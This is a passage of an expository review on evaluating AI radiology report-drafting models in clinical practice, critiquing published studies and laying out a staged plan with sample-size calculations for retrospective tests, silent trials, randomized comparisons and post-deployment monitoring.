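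Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe what they believe was the first prospective evaluation of a report-writing model in live radiology practice. It ran from November 2023 to April 2024 in Northwestern Medicine's 12-hospital system in Illinois. The model drafted reports for X-rays of every part of the body, using the new film, one earlier film and details such as the reason for the examination. A draft was usually ready within a few seconds. Radiologists with access could edit it as a template, but they had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently.

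The team compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft from the model with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported shortly before they first used it. The two sets had almost the same mix of chest and other X-rays. Average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The published margin of error for this 29.4-second saving is 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be under 10 seconds or over 50.

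The study did not randomly assign films to the two conditions. If radiologists opened drafts mainly for straightforward films, the model would seem to save more time than it did. A general speed-up over the winter is a less likely explanation, because a comparison group of radiologists without the model averaged 184 seconds before its introduction and 194 afterward, a difference that could be due to chance.

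The average also hides large differences between radiologists. Huang and colleagues give times for each of the 22 radiologists in a supplement. Four of them reported 77% of the films. The last row below is calculated from the individual figures.

| | Films with drafts | Seconds before | Seconds with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 3,267 | 131 | 128 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2,993 | 144 | 85 |
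| Radiologist 3 | 1,927 | 140 | 139 |
| Radiologist 4 | 1,072 | 133 | 136 |
| The other 18 | 2,721 | 141 | 127 |

These times imply that the drafts saved about 61 hours, 49 of them for Radiologist 2. The other 21 radiologists saved an average of 5 seconds per film, and seven of the 22 were slower with drafts than before. The average saving across all the films was about 18 seconds. The published figure of 29.4 seconds is higher, probably because the statistical analysis gave radiologists who used few drafts almost as much weight as those who used thousands.

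The association remained significant when the team left out any one radiologist. The evidence that radiologists tend to get faster is therefore fairly robust, but the number of hours a department would save depends heavily on which radiologists use the drafts.

On MIMIC-CXR, the Northwestern model had the lowest RadGraph-F1 of the models that Huang and colleagues compared. It scored 0.163 without any training on that collection, while MAIRA-2 scored 0.359. A hospital choosing from a leaderboard would probably have passed over the Northwestern model. But its engineers had trained it on 4.2 million examinations from Northwestern's own hospitals, and it scored 0.291 on new chest films from those hospitals. In an analysis that considered several factors together, the draft's RadGraph-F1 had no significant association with reporting time, whereas each word a radiologist changed was associated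 with about 1.2 extra seconds.

### Accuracy of the signed reports

Faster reporting is of little use if radiologists overlook the drafts' errors. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the signed reports without knowing which half had been written with drafts. They rated each report's clinical accuracy from 1 to 4, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.41). There were 17 later corrections among the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 among the 11,980 written without.

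Neither check could rule out a modest rise in serious errors. Suppose that 3% of reports contain a critical error in both groups. With 400 reports in each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. MAIRA-X's unedited reports had 1.6 points more critical errors than radiologists' reports did, and a rise of that size could easily have escaped this review. The count of corrections is weaker evidence still, because a radiologist can correct only an error that somebody has noticed.

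The same group later tried drafts for CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes results from 52,230 examinations, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest. The assisted examinations dated from January to April 2025. The team estimated that the drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter of the reporting time. This is a far larger saving than for X-rays, as expected for reports that take more than 20 minutes to write. The study again compared each radiologist's assisted work with their earlier work. The rate of later corrections did not differ, but as before, this rate does not include errors that nobody noticed.

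### Pneumothorax alerts that nobody saw

From February 5 to April 24, 2024, a warning system also searched each Northwestern draft for a pneumothorax that was unexpected and serious enough to need prompt attention. It excluded patients with a chest tube, recent chest surgery or a known pneumothorax, as well as drafts that used words such as "tiny" or "stable". In this silent trial, the system logged its alerts in real time but did not show them to the treating staff.

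The system screened 97,651 examinations. By the radiologists' final reports, 33 of these contained a pneumothorax that met the criteria and led to a call to the treating team. The system had flagged 24 of them:

sensitivity = 24 / 33 = 72.7%

With only 33 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 87%, so the true miss rate could be as low as about 13% or as high as about 46%. A hospital might reasonably accept a miss rate of 13% but not one of 46%.

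The system raised 78 alerts in total, about one a day for the whole health system.

| What the radiologist's report and the records showed | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Unexpected pneumothorax that met the criteria and led to a call | 24 |
| Pneumothorax that led to a call but did not meet the criteria | 6 |
| Other pneumothorax | 26 |
| No pneumothorax | 22 |

PPV is 31% (24/78) if only the first row counts as correct, and 72% if any pneumothorax counts. Either rate is tolerable at one alert a day, because a radiologist can check a film quickly.

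The specificity of 99.9% is less informative. Only about one examination in 3,000 had the target condition, and a system that never raised an alert would have had 100% specificity.

The reference standard is also incomplete because it depends on what the radiologists reported, so the 33 cases don't include any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed. However, the radiologists had described eight of the nine cases the model missed as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", and some of those patients may not have needed urgent treatment.

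The system's main potential benefit was speed. The median alert was ready 24 seconds after the examination, while the median call to the treating team came after 24.5 minutes. One emergency department discharged a patient with a large pneumothorax after a preliminary reading missed it, then called the patient back six hours later. Another patient's team learned of a pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray. Staff did not see the system's alerts during the study, so neither patient benefited from them. Alerts could help in such cases, but only a study that shows them to staff can establish whether staff act on them in time.

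### What 500 stored radiographs could not have predicted

Two years before, much of the same team had tested an earlier model on stored cases. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023) used 500 chest radiographs that a remote reading service and a hospital radiologist had both reported. Six emergency physicians rated these reports and the model's without knowing their source. The average rating on a 5-point scale was 3.22 for the model, 3.34 for the radiologists and 2.74 for the remote service. However, the model's sensitivity for any abnormality was 84.8%, lower than the remote service's 91.5%.

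This was a reasonable basis for a live study, and the later peer review also found no clear loss of quality. But only four of the 500 films showed a pneumothorax. At the rate found in the live study, 500 examinations would contain an average of 0.17 unexpected cases needing a call. Even an emergency department with ten times that rate would have supplied only one or two such cases, too few to estimate the sensitivity of an alert.

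Nobody edited the model's reports in the 2023 study, so the study could not have predicted how much time the drafts would save, or that one radiologist would save 59 seconds per film while another lost 21. It also could not have revealed delays in hospital data. The warning system needed a patient's location and earlier imaging results to exclude patients whose pneumothorax was already known or expected. The six alerts in the second row of the table above arose because some of that information reached the electronic record late. A test on old cases would normally miss such a delay, because the information is already in the stored record.

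### A trial that randomized radiologists

The Chinese trial of Janus-Pro-CXR, a chest X-ray model adapted from DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, adds randomization. It is described in a preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and a journal article, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*. Both report that a computer-generated sequence assigned junior radiologists at three hospitals to work with or without the model's drafts. For each patient, one junior from each group reported the film independently. A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised the reports before the hospital released a final version.

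| | Preprint (2025) | Journal article (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | NCT06874647 | NCT07117266 |
| Junior radiologists | 6 | 20 |
| Patients | 297 | 296 |
| Quality score out of 5, with / without drafts | 4.37 / 4.11 | 4.36 / 4.12 |
| Seconds per report, with / without drafts | 119.4 / 146.6 | 120.6 / 147.6 |
| Pneumonia reported, with / without drafts | 55.2% / 36.4% | 52.4% / 36.1% |

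The two accounts give such similar results that they probably describe largely the same patients. If so, they should also give the same number of radiologists, but they don't. Until the team explains the discrepancy, the trial deserves less confidence than its design would otherwise justify.

In the journal article, drafts raised the quality score by 0.25 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.28) and saved 27.0 seconds (19.2 to 34.8). These intervals are probably too narrow. The analysis compares the two reports for each of 296 patients, but the trial randomized radiologists, and a few naturally quick ones in one group could produce a difference without any help from the model. Suppose that juniors' average times typically vary by 30 seconds (one standard deviation). For two groups of ten, the margin of error from this source alone is

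1.96 × 30 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 26 seconds

which is about as large as the reported saving. For two groups of three, as in the preprint, it is 48 seconds. The true variation may be smaller among juniors with similar training, but neither account gives enough detail to exclude a chance difference between the groups.

Five experts also chose between the two juniors' reports. A majority preferred the report written with a draft in 54.3% of cases and the unaided one in the rest. With 296 patients, the margin of error is almost 6 points, so this result is consistent with no preference. A majority preferred the model's unedited report to the unaided junior's in only 30.4% of cases. The quality scores therefore suggest that a draft can help even a junior who would have written a better report than the model, but the preference test gives little support for this.

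The journal article attributes the rise in pneumonia diagnoses to greater confidence, with juniors turning "possible" findings into definite ones. But greater confidence is an improvement only if the diagnoses are right, and the trial did not check the films against CT. The preprint's list of patient characteristics records pneumonia in 43.4% of patients, apparently based on the final reports. If so, the rate of pneumonia diagnoses was 7 percentage points too low among unaided juniors and 12 points too high among juniors with drafts.

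An example in the preprint shows how this could happen. An unaided junior radiologist described clear lungs and a twisted aorta. The model's draft added bronchitis "with minor inflammatory changes" and calcium in the aorta, and the junior who had the draft kept all of it, nearly word for word. The senior radiologist's final report included the bronchitis but not the inflammatory changes or the calcium. Bai and colleagues present the case as one where the model improved a report. That is fair for the bronchitis, but the junior also accepted two additions that the senior radiologist left out.

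The final report is also an imperfect reference standard because the senior radiologist wrote it after seeing the juniors' reports, one of which was based on the model's draft. Some of the agreement between the draft-based report and the final report may therefore result from the draft's influence on the senior radiologist.

The trial's patients were also not typical, even though they were recruited prospectively. The trial excluded poor-quality films, and the journal article's main analysis left out patients who had earlier chest X-rays, although comparing new films with earlier ones is a large part of hospital work. Bai and colleagues also reduced the share of normal films from about half to about 30% to make the test harder. The time saved may therefore be different on a normal day's list. The study timed only the juniors, so it cannot show whether the senior radiologists had more or less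 to correct.

Much of the other evidence for the model is retrospective. Its AUC of 0.931 for pleural effusion comes from stored films, as do the expert ratings in which it scored higher than ChatGPT-4o. The trial collected the juniors' reporting times and the ratings of their reports prospectively. Every patient had a report from both groups, so the trial could not compare patient outcomes with and without the model.

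### How few studies measure safety or workload

Studies like these are rare. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review of the literature up to May 2026, found 101 peer-reviewed studies, covering text-only systems as well as VLMs.

| | Studies |
|---|---|
| All included studies | 101 |
| Prospective or real-world design | 5 |
| At least one clinically relevant outcome | 36 |
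| Usable results on workload | 11 |
| Usable results on safety | 6 |
| Low risk of bias | 0 |

The review counts even an expert's opinion of the text as a clinically relevant outcome, but nearly two thirds of the studies had no such outcome. Most of the studies also didn't test the use that hospitals are trying, in which clinicians work with the model's text as they draft a report. Only 15 studies tested this, and in 66 the model produced its output without a clinician's involvement.

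The reviewers judged all 68 retrospective or technical studies to have a high or serious risk of bias in how they handled failed or missing outputs. If a model returns nothing usable for 5% of films and the researchers drop those films, the published accuracy covers only the other 95%, whereas in a hospital somebody has to notice each failure and write the report.

AI help doesn't always save time. In a 2024 study, a model used the radiologist's findings to write the short summary at the end of a report. Readers changed about twice as many words in the model's drafts as in summaries written by radiologists, and took 18.3 seconds to edit them, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologists' summaries. In a study of brain MRI, by contrast, reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds with AI help. A time saving on full reports therefore doesn't guarantee one on every part of a report.

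The reviewers did not pool any results because no two studies had measured the same outcome in a compatible way. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, expert preference, safety and workload. A hospital could not have determined from the published studies whether the models were safe or unsafe.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Conditions in a clinic can prevent an accurate model from working well, as happened with an older kind of imaging AI. Google had built a system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with sensitivity and specificity above 90% on stored images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at clinics in Thailand.

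The nurses often took photographs in rooms that they could not darken properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. This was safer than guessing, as many of the VLMs that Cheng and colleagues tested did when given distorted scans. But patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost work. Some nurses thought the rejected images were readable. Slow internet connections also caused delays while patients queued, because the system had to upload each photograph before it could give a result.

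The effect on a screening program can be large. Take a model with 90% sensitivity that rejects the photographs of 20% of diseased patients. If none of those patients reach the specialist, the program detects

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

of the disease. If all of them go and the specialist misses nothing, it detects 92%. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, and the 20-point difference depends on lighting, transport and whether patients can afford the trip. Researchers who assemble a benchmark usually remove unreadable images first, as the Janus-Pro-CXR team did in its trial, so they remove this problem too.

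### Randomized evidence from breast screening

Mammography AI, another established type of imaging AI, has gone further in clinical testing than any of the VLMs above. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to mammography screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Recruitment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software sorted examinations for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

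The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that later results showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading for radiologists.

Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help women, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused illness. The trial therefore also followed the women to count interval cancers. The trial report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), defines these as cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers should be more common after a screening method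 that misses dangerous cancers.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

*AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's test of non-inferiority, which checks whether the new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. RACGP, the Australian general practitioners' college, reports that women in the AI group were 12% less likely to be diagnosed with an interval cancer, but the confidence interval includes an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced these cancers. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers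 of aggressive types, a promising result that rests on even fewer cases.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 338 screen-detected and 82 interval cancers with AI, against 262 and 93 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the trial cannot yet show how many of these would have caused harm.

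MASAI's findings are valuable to a screening program. Radiologists did 44% less reading, false positives barely changed, and interval cancers did not rise beyond the margin the investigators had set. The trial needed more than 100,000 women and almost five years from first enrollment to publication to show this for software with one narrow task. The live VLM studies measured reporting times, ratings and alerts over a few months, and none compared patients' later outcomes.

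## How to design a prospective evaluation

A hospital can run the cheapest and safest tests first, so that most unsuitable models fail before they affect anyone. The MASAI trial of mammography software enrolled 100,000 patients, and no hospital can do that for every new model. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends such a sequence for software that helps choose heart drugs: tests on old records and at other sites, silent running (in which the output doesn't affect care), small clinical studies, a randomized trial, and continued surveillance.

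This plan is for a hypothetical hospital that wants a VLM to draft chest radiograph reports in its emergency department, for a radiologist to correct and sign. The department takes 100 chest films a day, each from a different patient, and 2% show an urgent finding such as a pneumothorax or a misplaced breathing tube. The limits in the plan are examples, and a real hospital would have to set its own.

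| Stage | Question | Main measure | The project stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | What are the drafts for, and how much harm is too much? | Written limits | Doctors can't agree on the limits |
| 2. Retrospective test | Can the model read this hospital's films? | Urgent findings missed in 203 stored cases | It misses 12 or more |
| 3. Silent trial | Does it work on films as they arrive? | Sensitivity, and drafts that are late or missing | Sensitivity is below 90%, or over 2% of films have no usable draft in time |
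| 4. Supervised pilot | What do radiologists do with the drafts? | Critical errors in 2,000 signed reports | 75 or more reports have one |
| 5. Randomized comparison | Are signed reports as safe with drafts as without? | Difference in the rate of critical errors | A rise of 1 percentage point remains possible |
| 6. Monitoring | Does it stay safe? | Critical errors in 200 signed reports a month | 11 or more have one and the team can't find and fix the cause |

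### Intended use and failure limits

The first stage needs only meetings and a page of text. This hospital might write that the model drafts reports on frontal chest films of adults in the emergency department, that a qualified radiologist views every film, and that emergency doctors never see an unsigned draft. It should also list prohibited uses, such as drafting reports on films of children. Scientist Live's *New scientific review gives medical imaging foundation models a clinical reality test* describes a July 2026 review in which Chinese researchers call for defining prohibited uses, minimum image quality and clear responsibility for human review.

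The doctors then decide how much harm they would accept, which is easier if they convert percentages into numbers of patients. The department takes 36,500 films a year, so a rise of 1 percentage point in the critical error rate would mean 365 additional dangerous reports. Anyone who finds that number unacceptable should ask for a tighter limit now, because people are tempted to relax a limit once a model has narrowly failed it. The project should also stop here if nobody can name a problem that drafts would solve. For example, if emergency doctors already receive signed reports within minutes, faster reporting will change little.

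### How many cases the retrospective test needs

Suppose the team expects the model to find 95% of urgent findings and wants to know the true figure to within 3 percentage points. The number of true cases it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 203

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. At 2% prevalence, 203 cases require about 203 / 0.02 = 10,150 patients, or 102 days of films.

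Stored records make this much quicker, because the team can search old reports for urgent findings instead of grading all 10,150 films. It should also search for patients who received an urgent diagnosis within a few days of a film reported as normal, or the test will leave out the cases that radiologists missed. The films should be more recent than the model's training data. The model should read each film several times, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input (*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*).

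With 203 cases, a model that misses 11 has an estimated sensitivity of 94.6%, with a 95% interval that stays just above 90%. With 12 misses, the interval extends just below 90%, and the project stops under the plan. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% would still miss 12 or more cases by chance nearly a third of the time, so a hospital that wants to avoid rejecting good models needs more cases.

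A model that catches every urgent finding in 300 cases could still miss about one in 100 over the long run. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 300 cases with urgent findings is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because when there are no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

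### The silent trial

In the third stage, the silent trial, the model drafts a report for every new film but nobody treating the patient sees it. This can reveal faults that testing on stored data misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images and 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. It classified every kidney as blocked, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

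The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the blockage raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84 without retraining. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the version with the extra patient details reached an AUC of 0.91 and the version without them reached 0.92.

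Their results also show why a silent trial should test the threshold the hospital plans to use. After the format repair, the AUC looked respectable, but at the chosen threshold the image-only model's specificity was 26%, so it would have flagged about three quarters of the healthy kidneys for unnecessary attention.

The chest film project could fail in similar ways if, for example, the archive compresses images differently from the live system. Stored data can also include information that would not be available when the model has to answer. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, warns about test sets whose exclusion criteria depend on such information. A retrospective test might leave out films that a radiologist later called unreadable, but the live model has to process them.

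The team should record how often a draft report is missing, late or attached to the wrong patient, and how often the model receives a film outside its intended use. It also needs a rule for urgent findings that only the model has flagged. A radiologist outside the treating team could check these cases every day and call the department if the finding is real. These calls would let the model's output affect a few patients' care, which a silent trial is meant to avoid, but leaving a known pneumothorax untreated to protect the data would be hard to justify.

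Many silent trials measure much less. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians found on site. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) identify the lack of local evidence of performance, fairness and safety as a major gap. Silent trials have no formal guidelines. McCradden's group is writing guidance and would like the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

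That demand seems reasonable, since a silent trial poses little risk and its results can be used directly in later stages. A British service evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used its silent results to configure the software and prepare its safety documents. But a silent trial can't show how radiologists respond to drafts.

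### Finding the truth when most patients have no further test

About 98% of the patients in the silent trial have no urgent finding, and most will never have a CT scan. If the team counts only patients who had a scan, it will overestimate the model's sensitivity, because doctors tend to order scans when something is visible on the film, and visible disease is also easier for the model to detect. This is verification bias, which occurs when the chance of being checked depends on the result of the test under study or on something related to it.

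Suppose a weak model reads 10,000 films, 200 of which show an urgent finding. It flags 170 of these and 490 of the other 9,800, so its true sensitivity and specificity are 85% and 95%. The team checks all 660 flagged films but only a random tenth of the rest.

| | Urgent finding | No urgent finding | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 170 | 490 | All 660 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,310 | 934, of which 3 have an urgent finding |

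Counting only the checked films gives a sensitivity of 170 / 173, or 98%, which is too high, and a specificity of 931 / 1,421, or 66%, which is too low.

The team can correct this by weighting each film. Each unflagged film had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each miss in the sample counts as ten, and the estimated sensitivity is 170 / (170 + 30) = 85%. But the sample contains only three misses, which is compatible with a total of about 6 to 88 misses. That range gives a sensitivity between 66% and 97%, so the team can't tell whether the model meets the 90% limit.

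The team can do better by also using the radiologists' signed reports to choose which films to check. Suppose the radiologists caught 25 of the 30 urgent films the model missed, and wrongly reported urgent findings on 100 others that the model hadn't flagged. The team checks these 125 films, then a random tenth of the 9,215 films that neither the model nor the radiologists flagged. If that sample of about 920 contains no urgent finding, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 30 among all 9,215. Sensitivity is then between 76% (170 / 225) and 87% (170 / 195), so with only slightly more work the team now knows that the model has failed.

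Later medical records also help, especially when a patient returns within a week. They are incomplete, because some patients go to another hospital and some problems resolve unnoticed. A long interval also makes some correct readings look like misses, since a pneumothorax found on day six may not have been there on day one.

Verification bias becomes harder to avoid once radiologists can see the drafts. A draft that mentions a possible nodule may lead to a CT scan, so the model's output affects which of its claims are checked. The signed report is also no longer an independent reference standard if the radiologist started from the draft. The hospital should therefore measure the model's own accuracy before showing anyone the drafts.

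### Expert review

The plan needs experts for two separate jobs. A reference panel that hasn't seen the draft or the signed report decides what each film shows, using later scans and records where they exist. Graders who don't know whether the model was involved then compare each report with the panel's answer and judge how much any error matters. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* rated 61 of 68 retrospective or technical studies at high risk of bias because blinding was absent or unclear.

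Two radiologists should do each job independently, and a third should settle disagreements. None of them should work for the developer or grade their own reports. A program can put all reports into the same template so that formatting doesn't unblind the graders. The graders should first practice on about 50 reports and discuss their differences, since they might otherwise disagree about what counts as critical.

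A short severity scale is enough for this purpose:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No error | – |
| 1 | Error that would not affect care | An old rib fracture left out |
| 2 | Error that could cause a needless test or a short delay | A harmless scar described as a possible nodule |
| 3 | Critical error that could cause serious harm | A pneumothorax left out, or placed on the wrong side |

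Graders give each report the grade of its worst error. They also record whether that error is an omission or a false statement, because radiologists may catch the two at different rates. The team should publish how often the graders agreed on grade 3, because overall agreement can be misleading, as it was with AIRead.

The example above involved about 1,705 films. If two radiologists read each film, each reading takes 3 minutes, and a third radiologist has to settle 15% of cases, the reference panel needs about 183 hours. The sampling plan matters because reading all 10,000 films would take 1,075 hours.

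### The supervised pilot

In the fourth stage, radiologists see the drafts for the first time. Five of them report 2,000 films with access to the drafts. Another radiologist who hasn't seen the draft checks each film the same day, so that an error can be corrected before it does much harm.

The pilot should measure how often the radiologists correct wrong drafts. At MAIRA-X's rate of 4.6%, about 92 of 2,000 drafts would contain a critical error. If the radiologists correct 70 of these, their catch rate is 76%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The team should track the catch rate weekly to see whether it falls.

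The stopping limit is based on how often radiologists make critical errors without drafts, which the same graders can measure during the silent trial. If that rate is 3%, as in Sharma and colleagues' study, 2,000 signed reports should contain about 60 critical errors. Chance alone would produce 75 or more only about 3% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to stop. A lower count doesn't show that the drafts are safe, since a true rate of 3.5% would usually produce fewer than 75 errors.

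The developer can still change the software at this stage, as long as the team records every version and what happened after each change. The randomized comparison that follows needs either a fixed version or a plan, written in advance, for handling updates.

### The randomized comparison

The fifth stage compares signed reports with and without drafts over the same period. Finding no statistically significant difference wouldn't show that drafts are safe, so the trial needs a non-inferiority test with a fixed margin, as in MASAI. For a margin of 1 percentage point and a critical error rate of 3%, each group needs

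n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 4,560 films

The 1.96 sets the 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of success if drafts make no difference. The two groups together need 91 days of films. Cutting the margin from one point to half a point would quadruple the number of days.

With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 0.7 points. If critical errors are 0.2 points more common with drafts, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9 and the drafts pass. If they are 0.5 points more common, the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.2 and the project stops, even though the trial hasn't proved that drafts cause harm.

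A carelessly run study can let a bad model pass. For example, if radiologists ignore half of the drafts, the two groups will look more alike, whatever the drafts contain. The team should therefore analyze every film in its assigned group, including those whose draft never arrived, and then separately analyze the films whose draft the radiologist opened.

**Clustering.** The calculation assumes that the films are independent, but films read by the same radiologist are not. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between radiologists. If k radiologists read m films each, and the trial assigns whole radiologists to one group or the other, the films are worth only

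effective number = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent films. Take 20 radiologists with 456 films each and ρ = 0.01, which would mean that their true error rates typically differ from the 3% average by about 1.7 points. Their 9,120 films are worth about 1,640. Adding more films hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed k / ρ, or 2,000. The hospital would need more than 91 radiologists, however long the trial ran.

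Randomizing films rather than radiologists is much more efficient, because every radiologist reads some films with drafts and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel out. However, a radiologist who has come to rely on drafts may search less carefully when there isn't one, which would make the drafts look better than they are. The effect of drafts may also vary between radiologists, so the analysis still has to account for who read each film.

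A stepped-wedge design is better suited to changes that affect a whole department. For example, six hospitals might start without drafts, with one more, chosen at random, switching to drafts each month. The investigators compare each hospital with its own earlier results and with hospitals that haven't switched yet. The second comparison is essential because a winter rise in pneumonia would change the results even without drafts. Every hospital eventually gets the model, which makes recruitment easier. But with only six hospitals, one unusual site can distort the result. The drafts are also always concentrated in the later months, when other things may have improved too.

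The protocol should name a few patient subgroups in advance, such as people over 75 or those imaged with portable machines. If the team instead tested 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level after the trial, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Results from a small subgroup can also make a model look safer than it is. Kwong and colleagues found a sensitivity of 100% for girls in their second silent trial, with a published interval of 100% to 100%. That group had only six blocked kidneys, and detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 61%. Evaluators who find no problem in a small group should report how large a problem they could have missed.

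### Monitoring and re-testing after updates

Staff, scanners and patients change after a trial ends. Scientist Live's account recommends logging inputs, outputs, clinicians' edits, warnings and software versions. These logs are easy to monitor and can reveal a sudden fault, such as a week in which the drafts mention no tubes. But if clinicians make fewer edits, the logs can't show whether the drafts have improved or radiologists are checking them less carefully.

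The hospital therefore still needs experts to grade a random sample of signed reports. If they grade 200 reports a month and the critical error rate is normally 3%, they would find an average of six critical errors a month. An alarm set at 11 errors would go off falsely about one month in 25 and would catch a doubling of the error rate in about two thirds of months. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for a long time.

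After an update, the team can run the new version on the stored films from the retrospective test. Suppose the old version missed 10 of the 203 urgent findings and the new one misses 8. This small improvement could consist of eight old misses fixed and six new ones introduced. Radiologists who have learned where the old version was unreliable will not expect the new misses, so the team should look at the individual films as well as the totals.

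The next step is a short silent run, mainly to catch technical faults. Two weeks would supply 1,400 films and about 28 urgent findings. That is enough to expose a failure like the one in Kwong and colleagues' first trial, but 28 findings are far too few to measure sensitivity precisely.

Repeated testing creates two further problems. A developer who learns which stored films the model misread can tune the next version to them, so the hospital should keep the films private and regularly add new ones. Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to be up to 1 point worse than the last, five updates could lower performance by 5 points, so each version should be compared with the one that passed the trial.

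### What the reporting guidelines cover

Five guidelines list what researchers should disclose at different stages.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) has 18 new or modified items. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds 15 items to the standard checklist for trial protocols. Its companion paper for finished trials, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), adds 14. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) list 19 main items in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* and plan to update them regularly. DECIDE-AI (2022) has 17 AI-specific items for a system's first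 use on patients.

| Guideline | Applies to | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Accuracy studies (stages 2 and 3) | Why the team chose its reference standard, whether its assessors saw the model's output, how the team handled missing results |
| DECIDE-AI | Small early studies in live care (stage 4) | Users' experience and training, how often they disagreed with the system, errors and harm, changes to the software |
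| SPIRIT-AI | Protocols for randomized trials (before stage 5) | Intended use, handling of inputs and outputs, plan for analyzing errors |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of randomized trials (after stage 5) | Software version, which images the trial excluded, analysis of errors |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies that build, adapt or test a language model (any stage) | Version and last training date, prompts and settings, graders' qualifications and agreement, results after updates |

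A VLM study may need two of these reporting guidelines at once. For example, TRIPOD-LLM covers prompts and the grading of free text, while STARD-AI covers the reference standard in more detail. DECIDE-AI omits users' trust in the system because there was no accepted way to measure it, although trust partly determines how many wrong drafts a radiologist will sign.

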